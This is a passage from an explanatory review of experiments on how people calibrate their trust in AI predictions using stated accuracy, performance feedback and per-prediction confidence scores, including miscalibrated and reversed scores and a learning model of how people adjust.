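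### Comparing the model's score with one's own

The feedback screen gave participants two new facts, the model's score and their own. Yin and colleagues considered three comparisons that people might make when they adjust their trust:

| Comparison | Trust should rise if | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated against observed | the model's score is higher than its stated accuracy | Trust also rose when the score was lower |
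| Self against stated | the stated accuracy is higher than the person's own score | Trust also rose when the stated accuracy was lower |
| Self against observed | the model's score is higher than the person's own score | Consistent with the data |

The evidence against the first comparison comes from the groups that had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate. They then saw it score 80%, which should have disappointed them, yet their agreement fractions rose in the second half, as they did in every other group. Their switch fractions also rose, though in three of these four groups the increase could have been due to chance. Disappointment may have limited the increase, or there may have been less room for one because these groups already switched often.

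To separate the other two comparisons, Yin and colleagues looked at people whose own score fell between the model's stated and observed accuracy. For example, someone might read that the model's accuracy was 60%, see it get 80% right, and get 14 of 20, or 70%, right themselves. This person should trust the model less if they compare their score with the stated accuracy, and more if they compare it with the observed accuracy. The 176 people in this position switched more often, on average, in the second half. In the two larger groups, who had read 60%, the switch fraction rose by 0.15 and 0.11, both statistically significant increases.

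The remaining explanation is that people compared their own score with the model's, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model in the first half, so there is little evidence on whether people who beat a model trust it less. Because every participant saw the feedback screen, researchers also cannot rule out that people followed the model more because they had got used to it.

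One group in the second experiment did not fit the pattern of people following the model more when it had done better than they had. These people had read that the model's accuracy was 90%, saw it score 55%, and had scored below 55% themselves. Their agreement fraction rose by 0.017, their switch fraction fell by 0.012, and their self-reported trust fell by 0.36 points out of ten, but all three changes could be due to chance. When a model falls far short of its stated accuracy, people may not trust it more even if it is better than they are.

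Based on these findings, Yin and colleagues suggest having people try a task before they use a model, so that they can judge how good they are at it. In the experiment, people also saw their scores. If they hadn't, they might have continued to overestimate themselves.

### Why twenty tasks are a weak test

People gave considerable weight to the model's score on twenty events, although such a score is imprecise. If a model is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tasks, its observed accuracy typically varies around *p* by the standard error:

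standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a model is right 80% of the time in the long run, the standard error of its score on 20 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the true value, so this model could plausibly score anywhere from roughly 62% to 98%. A person would need to see about 250 tasks to narrow that range to 5 points either way.

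A score of 16 out of 20 is weak evidence of which model a person has. A model with a long-run accuracy of 80% gets exactly this score 22% of the time, but one with 70% accuracy gets it 13% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy 9%.

The stated figures came from 500 cases, so they were much more precise, with a margin of error of less than 3 points for a 90% figure. If the new events resembled the test cases, a person could combine the two sets of results. The model would then have been right on 450 + 16 = 466 of 520 cases, or 89.6%, so the feedback should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of it. The participants could not do this calculation because they knew only that the test data set was "large". They also had good reason to give their own experience extra weight, since new cases may differ from test cases.

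The size of the gap between stated and observed accuracy can help a person decide which figure to believe. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 is weak evidence against the stated accuracy. It will get 11 or fewer less than once in 10,000 sets of 20. People who read 90% and then saw a score of 55% were right to suspect that the stated accuracy did not apply to the events they were shown. Yin and colleagues worry more about people rejecting an accurate model because it was unlucky on the first few tasks than about people trusting an inaccurate one.

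### Judging a model without any accuracy figure

People often use a model without being told its accuracy or getting feedback on its predictions. A college, for example, may wait years to learn whether an admission decision was good, and it will never learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked how people judge a model in this situation, and suspected that they go by how often it agrees with them.

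Lu and Yin used the speed-dating task again. In a pilot study, they found events where most people gave the same answer and felt sure of it, whether or not they were right. They then had 301 people judge twenty of these events with one of three models. All three models were right 70% of the time, but one agreed with the majority's answer on 40% of the events, another on 70% and the third on 100%. Participants received no feedback. They then judged ten events that people in the pilot had felt unsure about, and all three models made the same predictions on these.

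People whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to switch to its answers on the last ten events. Switching differed by 0.49 standard deviations between the highest and lowest levels of agreement. These people also believed their model was more accurate, although all three models were equally accurate. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong. People who judge a model by how often it agrees with them will rely too much on one that shares their mistakes and undervalue one that could correct them.

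In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first twenty events that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People followed the model more if its accuracy was 80%, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect overall. Among people who saw the 80% figure, those whose model had disagreed with them more often tended to follow it more, but this difference could be due to chance.

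Lu and Yin attribute this to these people starting to doubt themselves. Participants saw only the model's score, but they could infer something about their own. If a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a person disagrees with it on half of them, the person is right on at most 70%. This fits the earlier finding that people compare the model's accuracy with their own.

### Later tests of stated accuracy

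Gaole He and colleagues tested whether people underuse accuracy figures because they do not understand them. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications with help from a system. One group saw only its recommendations, another also read that its accuracy was 75%, and a third read the same figure with an analogy. Each participant in the third group read one analogy, which described the system as about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

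Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system. Final answers were right 54% of the time with no figure, 55% with the figure alone and 48% with an analogy. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so most people would have done better by always accepting its recommendation.

The analogies had their own problems. Some participants knew nothing about French trains, and one thought weather forecasts were wrong most of the time. Of the 57 people who commented negatively on the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough without one. The researchers then ran a follow-up in which 248 people each saw all three analogies. Participants were much more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains, but they relied on the system just as much with either analogy.

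These results do not necessarily contradict the speed-dating experiments. As He and colleagues point out, people in those experiments followed the model more only when its stated accuracy was 90% or above, and 75% is closer to the figures that had no effect. He and colleagues' sample was also too small to detect effects below a moderate size (an η² of about 0.06). Yin and colleagues found an effect of roughly that size with figures of up to 95%, so a single figure of 75% could have had a smaller effect that the experiment missed.

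People followed the system too little, He and colleagues think, because they overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study, people working alone got only 43% of the applications right. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants how good they thought they were.

Stating a low accuracy can raise trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that, in a task of detecting deceptive text, people trusted a model more when they read that its accuracy was 50% than when they read no figure. On a yes-or-no question, 50% is no better than a coin toss. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, which suggests that some people had taken any percentage as a recommendation. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another experiment on deception, an accuracy statement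 and written guidelines did not significantly raise trust.

A large experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") supports the view that stating a middling accuracy figure has little effect. In it, 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI then suggested "over 21" or "under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. About half had read who developed the AI, that it was right about 76% of the time, and that it was better than most humans.

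This information hardly changed how people used the AI's suggestions. At the end, those who had received it believed on average that the AI was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups underestimated the AI, which was right 76.3% of the time. Participants' first estimates pointed to the correct answer 61.8% of the time, and their revised estimates did so 66.2% of the time.

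The AI did better than 98.4% of the participants' first estimates, so the statement that it was better than most humans was true. But the statement did not have the effect that personal scores seem to have had in the speed-dating experiments. People may assume they are exceptions until they see their own results, although no experiment described here compared the two kinds of message directly.

A larger gap between stated accuracies does produce a difference in how closely people's judgments match the AI's. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants and a fictitious AI, described as either 54% or 89% accurate, rated each account on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the AI called an account a lie, participants' ratings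 were on average 22 points closer to "true" than the AI's if its stated accuracy was 54%, and 17 points closer if it was 89%, a small difference of 0.13 standard deviations.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the stated accuracy from that of the actual accuracy, because the AI's judgments were in fact right about 54% or 89% of the time. People may have followed the better AI more because its judgments were more convincing. Loconte and colleagues also measured how well the ratings separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People still followed the more accurate AI too little, scoring only 0.76 with its help when it scored 0.90 alone. Participants who rated their own judgment more highly relative to the AI's tended to deviate more from its ratings.

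### What an accuracy figure cannot tell a user

Even someone who believes a stated accuracy and weighs it correctly can use it only to choose a general policy for handling disagreements with the model. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The model alone will be right on 27% of all questions and the person alone on 7%, so they will disagree on 34%. The model will be right in 79% of those disagreements (27 ÷ 34). If the person knows nothing else, their best policy is to switch to the model's answer every time. If they switch in a random half of the disagreements, they will be right in only half of all the disagreements on average.

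In Lu and Yin's second experiment, people's reliance on the model followed a similar pattern whether the model was right or wrong. Learning that a model is accurate can thus lead people to accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct answers.

More detailed accuracy figures can help a little, but people may misread them. Kovach and colleagues also told their informed group that the AI recognized 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. Its "under 21" answers were nevertheless right more often (80% of the time) than its "over 21" answers (73%). The AI answered "over 21" too readily, so it correctly identified more of the people over 21 but also mislabeled more of those under 21. Participants who had read the figures thought the "over 21" answers were more reliable, estimating on average that they were right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for "under 21".

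Even if participants had understood these figures perfectly, they would have had only two levels of reliability for 160 faces. A person who is told only that a model is right 90% of the time can expect about two mistakes in twenty predictions, but doesn't know which predictions are wrong. Rechkemmer and Yin showed people both the model's accuracy and a confidence score for each prediction.

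## Experiments that show a confidence score for each prediction

A confidence score can show people which predictions to doubt, but it is only useful if they act on it. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people act on these scores and whether doing so improves their decisions.

### The income experiment

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status, each with a number showing how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. The researchers added these numbers and 20 practice cases to help participants do about as well as the model. If the model had been far better, participants could have succeeded by following it every time.

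Eight groups of nine people differed in whether they saw the confidence score, whether they saw the model's prediction, and whether the model used marital status, its most important attribute. Participants whose model did not use marital status read that they had information the model lacked.

Zhang and colleagues worded the scores as frequencies ("correct N times out of 10") and checked that they were well calibrated.

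Participants who did not see the model's prediction gave their own answer first. For example, someone might answer "below $50,000" and then read that the model was correct 9 times out of 10 on similar people. They had to keep their answer or hand the case to the model, without knowing whether the two answers matched. People face this kind of choice when they have to delegate a decision in advance or when an AI system takes time to respond. For the groups that did not see the prediction, the switch fraction is the share of all cases they handed to the model.

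Each participant judged 40 cases, eight from each of the five confidence bands. This sample included more low-confidence cases than a random one would have, so the model's accuracy fell from 84% on test data to 75% in the experiment. A calibrated model should score about 75% on this mix, because the midpoints of the bands (55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%) average 75%.

People who saw confidence scores switched to the model's prediction more often overall than people who did not (p = 0.035). The increase came from cases with scores above 80%. There was little difference at lower scores, though below 60% people who saw the scores seemed to switch slightly less often. People who did not see scores switched at about the same rate at every confidence level, even though they learned after each case whether the model had been right.

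The scores had this effect whether or not people could see the prediction. Knowing that the model had no information about marital status made no detectable difference to how often people switched.

### Why accuracy did not improve

The scores improved trust calibration but did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Zhang and colleagues think the scores did not improve accuracy because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was low, people were also less accurate than usual, so their own answers were no better than the model's. When its confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already and had few answers to change.

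On a yes-or-no question, if two parties disagree, exactly one of them is right. A person's final accuracy therefore has two parts, assuming they never abandon an answer that the model shares:

final accuracy = share of cases where both are right + share where they disagree and the person chooses the right answer

Confidence scores can raise only the second part. For example, suppose a model judges 20 cases and is right on 9 of the 10 where its confidence is high and 6 of the 10 where it is low. Anna and Ben each get 15 of the 20 right on their own, the same as the model. Anna finds the same cases hard as the model does, while Ben makes most of his mistakes on cases that the model finds easy:

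| Person | Model's confidence | Both right | Only the model right | Only the person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | High | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anna | Low | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | High | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Low | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose that without confidence scores, Anna and Ben each switch to the model's answer in a random half of the cases where they disagree with it. Both average 15 correct answers. With the scores, they switch whenever the model's confidence is high and keep their own answer whenever it is low. Anna still gets 15, because she never disagrees with the model when its confidence is high and is right as often as the model when it is low. Ben gets 18, nine from each set of cases.

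The participants were more like Anna, except that they were less accurate than the model in every confidence band.

The experiment was small, but its evidence on trust calibration is fairly strong (p < 0.001), partly because each participant judged cases in every band. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. With 36 people who saw scores and 36 who did not, each judging 40 cases, chance alone gives the difference in final accuracy a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a small improvement could easily have gone undetected. Groups of nine are also too small to rule out that seeing the prediction, or having extra information, changes how people use the scores.

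### How much human and AI errors overlap

Later work supports the idea that people and AI systems often struggle with the same cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, on questions that included science, reading comprehension and spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, while the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. On the questions where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, but people were right on only 28.4%.

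Xu and colleagues then had a computer choose between the AI's answer and the people's, using rules based on how confident each was. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, which was not detectably better than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule could have reached only about 78%. The confidence scores were also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, they were no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

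A confidence score doesn't always show people when their own judgment is better than the AI's. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 images of skin showed cancer. The participants were right 53% of the time on their own, and the AI was right on 12 of the 15 images. Yet most participants correctly judged two of the three images that the AI got wrong. On one of them, 86% recognized a cancer that the AI had called benign with an unadjusted confidence of 94%. Those participants would have switched to a wrong answer if they had trusted the AI because of its high confidence.

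Researchers have also studied the question mathematically. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a threshold based on the correlation between human and AI errors. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) considers how much the human and the AI rely on the same evidence. In its simulations, a decision rule with calibrated trust raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points when the AI was strong, but hardly at all when it was weak.

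### Larger and newer tests

A larger, preregistered experiment did find a gain in accuracy. For *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) recruited 445 people. Some predicted incomes from the same kind of census data that Zhang and colleagues had used, and others predicted credit risk or whether students would pass a course. Participants worked alone, with an AI's predictions, or with its predictions and a graphic showing how certain each one was.

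People with the graphic were more accurate than people with only the predictions, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, the graphic added about a quarter as much accuracy as the predictions did. Only 7 of 148 people with the graphic and 2 of 150 without it did better than the AI. Marusich and colleagues point out that people had no information that the AI lacked.

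This result doesn't necessarily contradict the income experiment, which was too small to detect such a gain reliably. The quality of the scores may also matter. Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to check that their certainty estimates were good before showing them to participants. People can't do that when they use an AI to predict something they don't yet know. Participants also saw the AI's prediction before giving any answer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they switched to the AI's answer more selectively.

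In most newer experiments, people respond to confidence, though not always as they did in the income experiment. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low confidence reduced trust and agreement with the AI and made people take longer over a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust only slightly, and performance fell a little, probably because people relied on the AI too much. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw an AI helper's confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice, as long as the confidence was appropriate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict switching in a question-answering task.

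There is little evidence on how communicating confidence affects trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers on the subject, with an average of 151 participants.

### Confident accusations of lying

In December 2025, Loconte and colleagues reported a result that appears to be the opposite of Zhang and colleagues'. Their lie-detection experiment used a fictitious AI with a stated accuracy of 54% or 89%. People departed further from the AI's judgments when its confidence was higher, especially when it judged that someone was lying.

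Each participant rated ten accounts on the same scale as the AI, from 0 (lie) to 100 (truth), and read why the writer might have lied. AI ratings near the middle indicated low confidence, and ratings near either end indicated high confidence.

Loconte and colleagues found that when either AI classified an account as a lie, participants' ratings were on average 13 points further from the AI's at the highest of five confidence levels than at the lowest. When it classified an account as true, the distance hardly depended on confidence. They had expected people to stay closer to the accurate AI when it was more confident.

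These were the average differences between participants' ratings and the AI's, where a positive number means that participants rated the account as more truthful:

| AI's judgment | AI's confidence | 54% accurate AI | 89% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Lowest | +6 | +8 |
| Lie | Highest | +40 | +26 |
| Truth | Lowest | +6 | +8 |
| Truth | Highest | −23 | −15 |

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people usually assume others are honest and are reluctant to make false accusations, which can do serious harm. Participants also tended to overestimate their own ability to detect lies, so a very confident AI may have seemed overconfident to them.

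Part of the result may have a simpler explanation in how the experiment measured disagreement. A very confident accusation is close to 0 on the scale, so almost any other answer is further toward "truth". Suppose a person would rate an account 65 without help, and always answers halfway between that and the AI's rating. If the AI's rating is 45, they answer 55, which is 10 points away. If it is 5, they answer 35, which is 30 points away. The distance triples, even though they accepted the confident accusation and rejected the less confident one. On a yes-or-no measure such as the agreement fraction, they would seem to trust the AI more when it was confident.

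The averages suggest that something like this happened with the 89% accurate AI. Its least confident accusations scored about 45 on the scale, and its most confident about 5. Adding the differences in the table gives average participant ratings of about 53 and 31. Participants' ratings therefore moved toward "lie" when this AI was more confident, but by less than the AI's own scores did. With the 54% accurate AI, the corresponding ratings were about 51 and 45, so its confidence had much less influence.

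Loconte and colleagues paired the accounts with confidence levels at random, so the AI was no more likely to be right when it was confident. Following its confident judgments more closely would not have helped people choose which judgments to believe. Participants also had no financial incentive to be accurate. The difference between the two AIs in how confidence affected people is uncertain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers added back the 120 excluded participants, most of whom had failed attention checks.

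### Percentages, frequencies, words and graphics

Zhang and colleagues presented every score as a frequency, so they could not tell whether a percentage would have worked as well. Cao and colleagues compared the two formats in their skin-cancer experiment. One group saw no score, another saw the model's unadjusted score as a percentage, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth group saw the calibrated score as a frequency, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

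Only the group shown confidence as frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher (p < 0.001). In the groups shown percentages, switching had no detectable relationship to confidence, and improving the percentages' calibration had no clear benefit. But people shown frequencies did not feel they understood the scores better, and they still switched to the AI's wrong answers in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people shown no score. The evidence for frequencies is also limited because it comes from 103 disagreements among about 13 people.

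The choice of graphic may matter less. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues showed certainty either as a needle on a dial or as a plot made of dots, and compared a single estimate with a range of likely values. Neither choice made a detectable difference to accuracy. *Missing Pieces* (2024) also tested ranges, in a study of gig drivers who used an AI tool to estimate their earnings. The researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust and reliance, but different ways of showing uncertainty did not affect either uniformly.

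In the largest comparison of formats, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some people saw the chatbot's confidence as a label ("high" or "low"), a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, or a phrase in the answer accompanied by sources. Others saw only sources or no indicator.

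People who saw a label reported slightly more trust (0.13 standard deviations) than people who saw a percentage. Differences between the formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The level of confidence also had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference may have been small because each person saw only one answer and had nothing to compare its score with, whereas participants in the income experiment saw scores from across the whole range.

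Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but the users disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to.

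## Experiments with misleading confidence scores

In the income experiment, Zhang and colleagues checked that their confidence scores were well calibrated before showing them to anyone. Users of real systems can't count on well-calibrated scores. Li and Steyvers (2026) note in *Learning to Trust* that neural networks and language models are particularly prone to overconfidence.

A model is overconfident if, for example, its predictions scored at 90% are right only 70% of the time. It is underconfident if, for example, its predictions scored at 60% are right 80% of the time. Its confidence is reversed if higher scores go with lower accuracy, for example if predictions scored at 80% are right 20% of the time and those scored at 20% are right 80%.

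Misleading confidence scores can still be useful to someone who knows how they are wrong. If a model's scores are always 20 points too high, a person can subtract 20 points. Scores are useless only if right and wrong answers get the same scores. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well an AI's scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They calculate that a less accurate AI with higher metacognitive sensitivity can sometimes lead to better human decisions, provided people read the scores correctly.

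### Noticing bad scores

In 2024, researchers ran two online experiments to test whether people notice miscalibrated confidence scores. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

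Participants judged ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then judged thirty more. In the first experiment, they never learned which answers were correct. They found it hard to tell that the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and tended to trust its scores as given. This led them to accept more of the AI's wrong answers when it was overconfident and reject more of its right answers when it was underconfident. Both groups benefited less from the AI than the group with calibrated scores.

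Participants were unlikely to notice the 10-point gap, because they could compare the AI's answers only with their own, which were wrong about a third of the time. Even feedback on all ten photographs would have helped little, because the standard error of a 70% accuracy over ten tasks is 14 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. They would have needed feedback on about 84 photographs for the gap to equal two standard errors.

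In the second experiment, participants read at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also received feedback on the ten practice photographs, but not on the thirty that followed. Most participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognized that it was miscalibrated. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers than those who had an overconfident AI in the first experiment, but they also rejected more of its right ones, so they did not benefit significantly more from its help. On average, the AI's help raised accuracy by 8.0% in the overconfident group and 7.0% in the underconfident group, compared with 12.5% in the calibrated group.

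People who knew that the scores were wrong also trusted the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as those in the calibrated group. This loss of trust is especially odd for the underconfident AI, because learning that an AI is right more often than its scores suggest is a reason to follow it more. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, and see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

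The wording of the warning may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, it gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. This 20-point gap was twice the real one, so anyone who corrected the scores by that amount would have trusted the AI too little. Participants also received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered trust.

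### Bets after confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when an AI's confidence scores are reliable at first and then briefly misleading. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet 0 to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they had won. The questions were about invented events, such as the discovery of a painting in a hidden vault, so nobody could look up the answers.

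The size of the bet was the measure of trust. If a person is right with probability *p* and bets *b* cents, the expected gain is:

expected gain = *b* × (2*p* − 1)

Someone who is 80% sure and bets 8 cents can expect to gain 4.8 cents. A person who cared only about average winnings would bet the full 10 cents whenever they were more than 50% sure, so smaller bets suggest caution. The measure is closer to trust in the scores as a guide than to trust in the AI's answers, because people can also bet heavily that an answer is wrong.

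Each participant saw 60 questions. In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores between 45% and 85% for right answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these scores calibrated. The scores separated right from wrong answers very well, but they were not calibrated by the usual definition, because every answer with a score above 55% was right.

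Another group saw confident errors (wrong answers with scores of 70% or more) on questions 11 to 15. The other 55 questions were like the control group's. People in this group then bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They were also worse at judging whether the AI's answers were right (78% of their judgments were correct, compared with 89%).

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

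| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The drop after a single error could be due to chance. Bets fell further with three and five errors, but not with seven or nine. After question 40, people who had seen five errors judged the AI's answers about as well as people who had seen none, but still bet 1.5 cents less. They could read the scores again but remained reluctant to rely on them. The recovery was "slow" only relative to the length of the experiment, which took participants less than seven minutes on average.

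Another group saw five unconfident correct answers, with scores between 10% and 40%. These also lowered bets, but by less than confident errors did. After question 15, people won an average of 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after unconfident correct answers and 4.0 after confident errors.

Confident errors may have reduced trust more than unconfident correct answers did partly because they were errors. By question 15, an AI that had made five confident errors had answered about 47% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for an AI that had given five unconfident correct answers. No group saw five extra errors with low confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much trust people lost from the errors alone. But misleading scores must have had some effect of their own, because unconfident correct answers lowered bets even though they improved the AI's record. *Do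 humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* found that when people know how accurate human advisers are, they also penalize those who are confident and wrong.

Participants also came to distrust the AI on other kinds of question. When it made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, participants later bet an average of 5.0 cents on that kind of question and 5.4 cents on the other.

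### Learning to correct the scores

In March 2026, Li and Steyvers reported an experiment in which the scores were misleading throughout. The 200 participants each completed 50trials. In each trial, they watched colored dots move for one second, saw which color the AI had picked as having the most dots, along with its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They were immediately told whether it was, and earned one cent for each correct judgment. Each color actually had the same number of dots, so only the score could help them.

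The AI was right half the time, which meant that people could not do well by always accepting or always rejecting its answers. To generate the scores, Li and Steyvers used log odds:

log odds of *c* = ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

A score of 50% has log odds of 0, 73% has log odds of 1, and 27% has log odds of −1. On this scale, the scores for right answers came from one bell curve and the scores for wrong answers from another. The curves had centers 2 units apart and standard deviations of 0.5, so they hardly overlapped. Someone who knew the curves could use the scores to judge correctly whether an answer was right or wrong 97% of the time.

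Participants were randomly divided among four conditions, which differed only in where the curves lay:

| Condition | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best cutoff for accepting an answer | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
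| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but 19% in the last ten trials, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers.

People with the reversed scores started below chance because they trusted the high scores. They improved a great deal but remained well behind the others. 44% of them failed to learn, meaning that they judged no more than 60% of the last twenty answers correctly, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

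### The learning model

To explain how people adjusted, Li and Steyvers fitted a mathematical model to their judgments. It assumes that a person translates the AI's score *c* into a belief *v*, the probability that the AI is right:

log odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × (log odds of *c*)

The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, and a higher *b* means more trust at every score. The number *w* is their sensitivity to confidence. If *w* is large, a small difference in score changes their belief a lot. If it is 0, they ignore the score, and if it is negative, they trust the AI more when its score is low. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value.

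After each trial, the person learns the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference between the outcome and the belief is the prediction error, which changes both numbers:

prediction error = *g* − *v*

new *b* = *b* + α<sub>b</sub> × prediction error

new *w* = *w* + α<sub>w</sub> × prediction error × (log odds of *c*)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists have long used to describe learning from surprises. The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> determine how much a surprise changes each number. In the model, each rate can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

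Li and Steyvers estimate that people started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. Suppose such a person sees a score of 80%, which has log odds of 1.39. The log odds of their belief are 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, so they think the AI is 83% likely to be right. If the AI is wrong, the prediction error is −0.83. In the overconfident condition, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so the person's *b* falls to 0.22 and their *w* to 0.63. The next time they see a score of 80%, they think the AI is 75% likely to be right.

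In the overconfident condition, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, and in the underconfident condition it rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in both, as it did in the standard condition. These values imply that people ended up accepting answers with scores above about 66% from the overconfident AI and above about 29% from the underconfident one. The 29% cutoff is close to the best one for that AI, but the 66% cutoff is somewhat too low.

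With reversed scores, people who learned ended with an average sensitivity (*w*) of −2.15, so they were reading the scale in reverse. Those who did not learn ended near 0, so they had stopped using the scores. The two groups differed mainly in how quickly they changed their sensitivity. After a wrong answer, the learning rate for *w* was 0.50 for those who learned and 0.015 for the others.

The model's predictions matched people's judgments on 75% of trials. People changed their judgments much as they would have if they were calculating log odds, though this doesn't mean that they actually did the calculation.

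### When people correct scores and when they give up

People in the city experiment noticed the bad scores only after a warning, while people in the other two experiments could notice them from feedback. Noticing led people to correct for the scores in the dot experiment, but it made them more generally distrustful in the city experiment and the third one.

One reason is that the scores in the dot experiment were wrong in the same way on every trial, so people could learn a rule that kept working. In the betting game, the scores were misleading for a few questions and then became reliable again. Participants could not know that the confident errors were over, so some caution was reasonable, but it cost them money. The same change in behavior can therefore be a useful correction or a harmful loss of trust, depending on whether the scores stay misleading.

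People in the city experiment knew whether the scores were too high or too low, but they had no feedback on the last thirty photographs to help them work out by how much. They could also ignore the AI and keep their own answer. In the dot experiment, people had no information of their own and would have had to guess if they ignored the AI, so the experiment could not show whether they would have preferred to stop using it.

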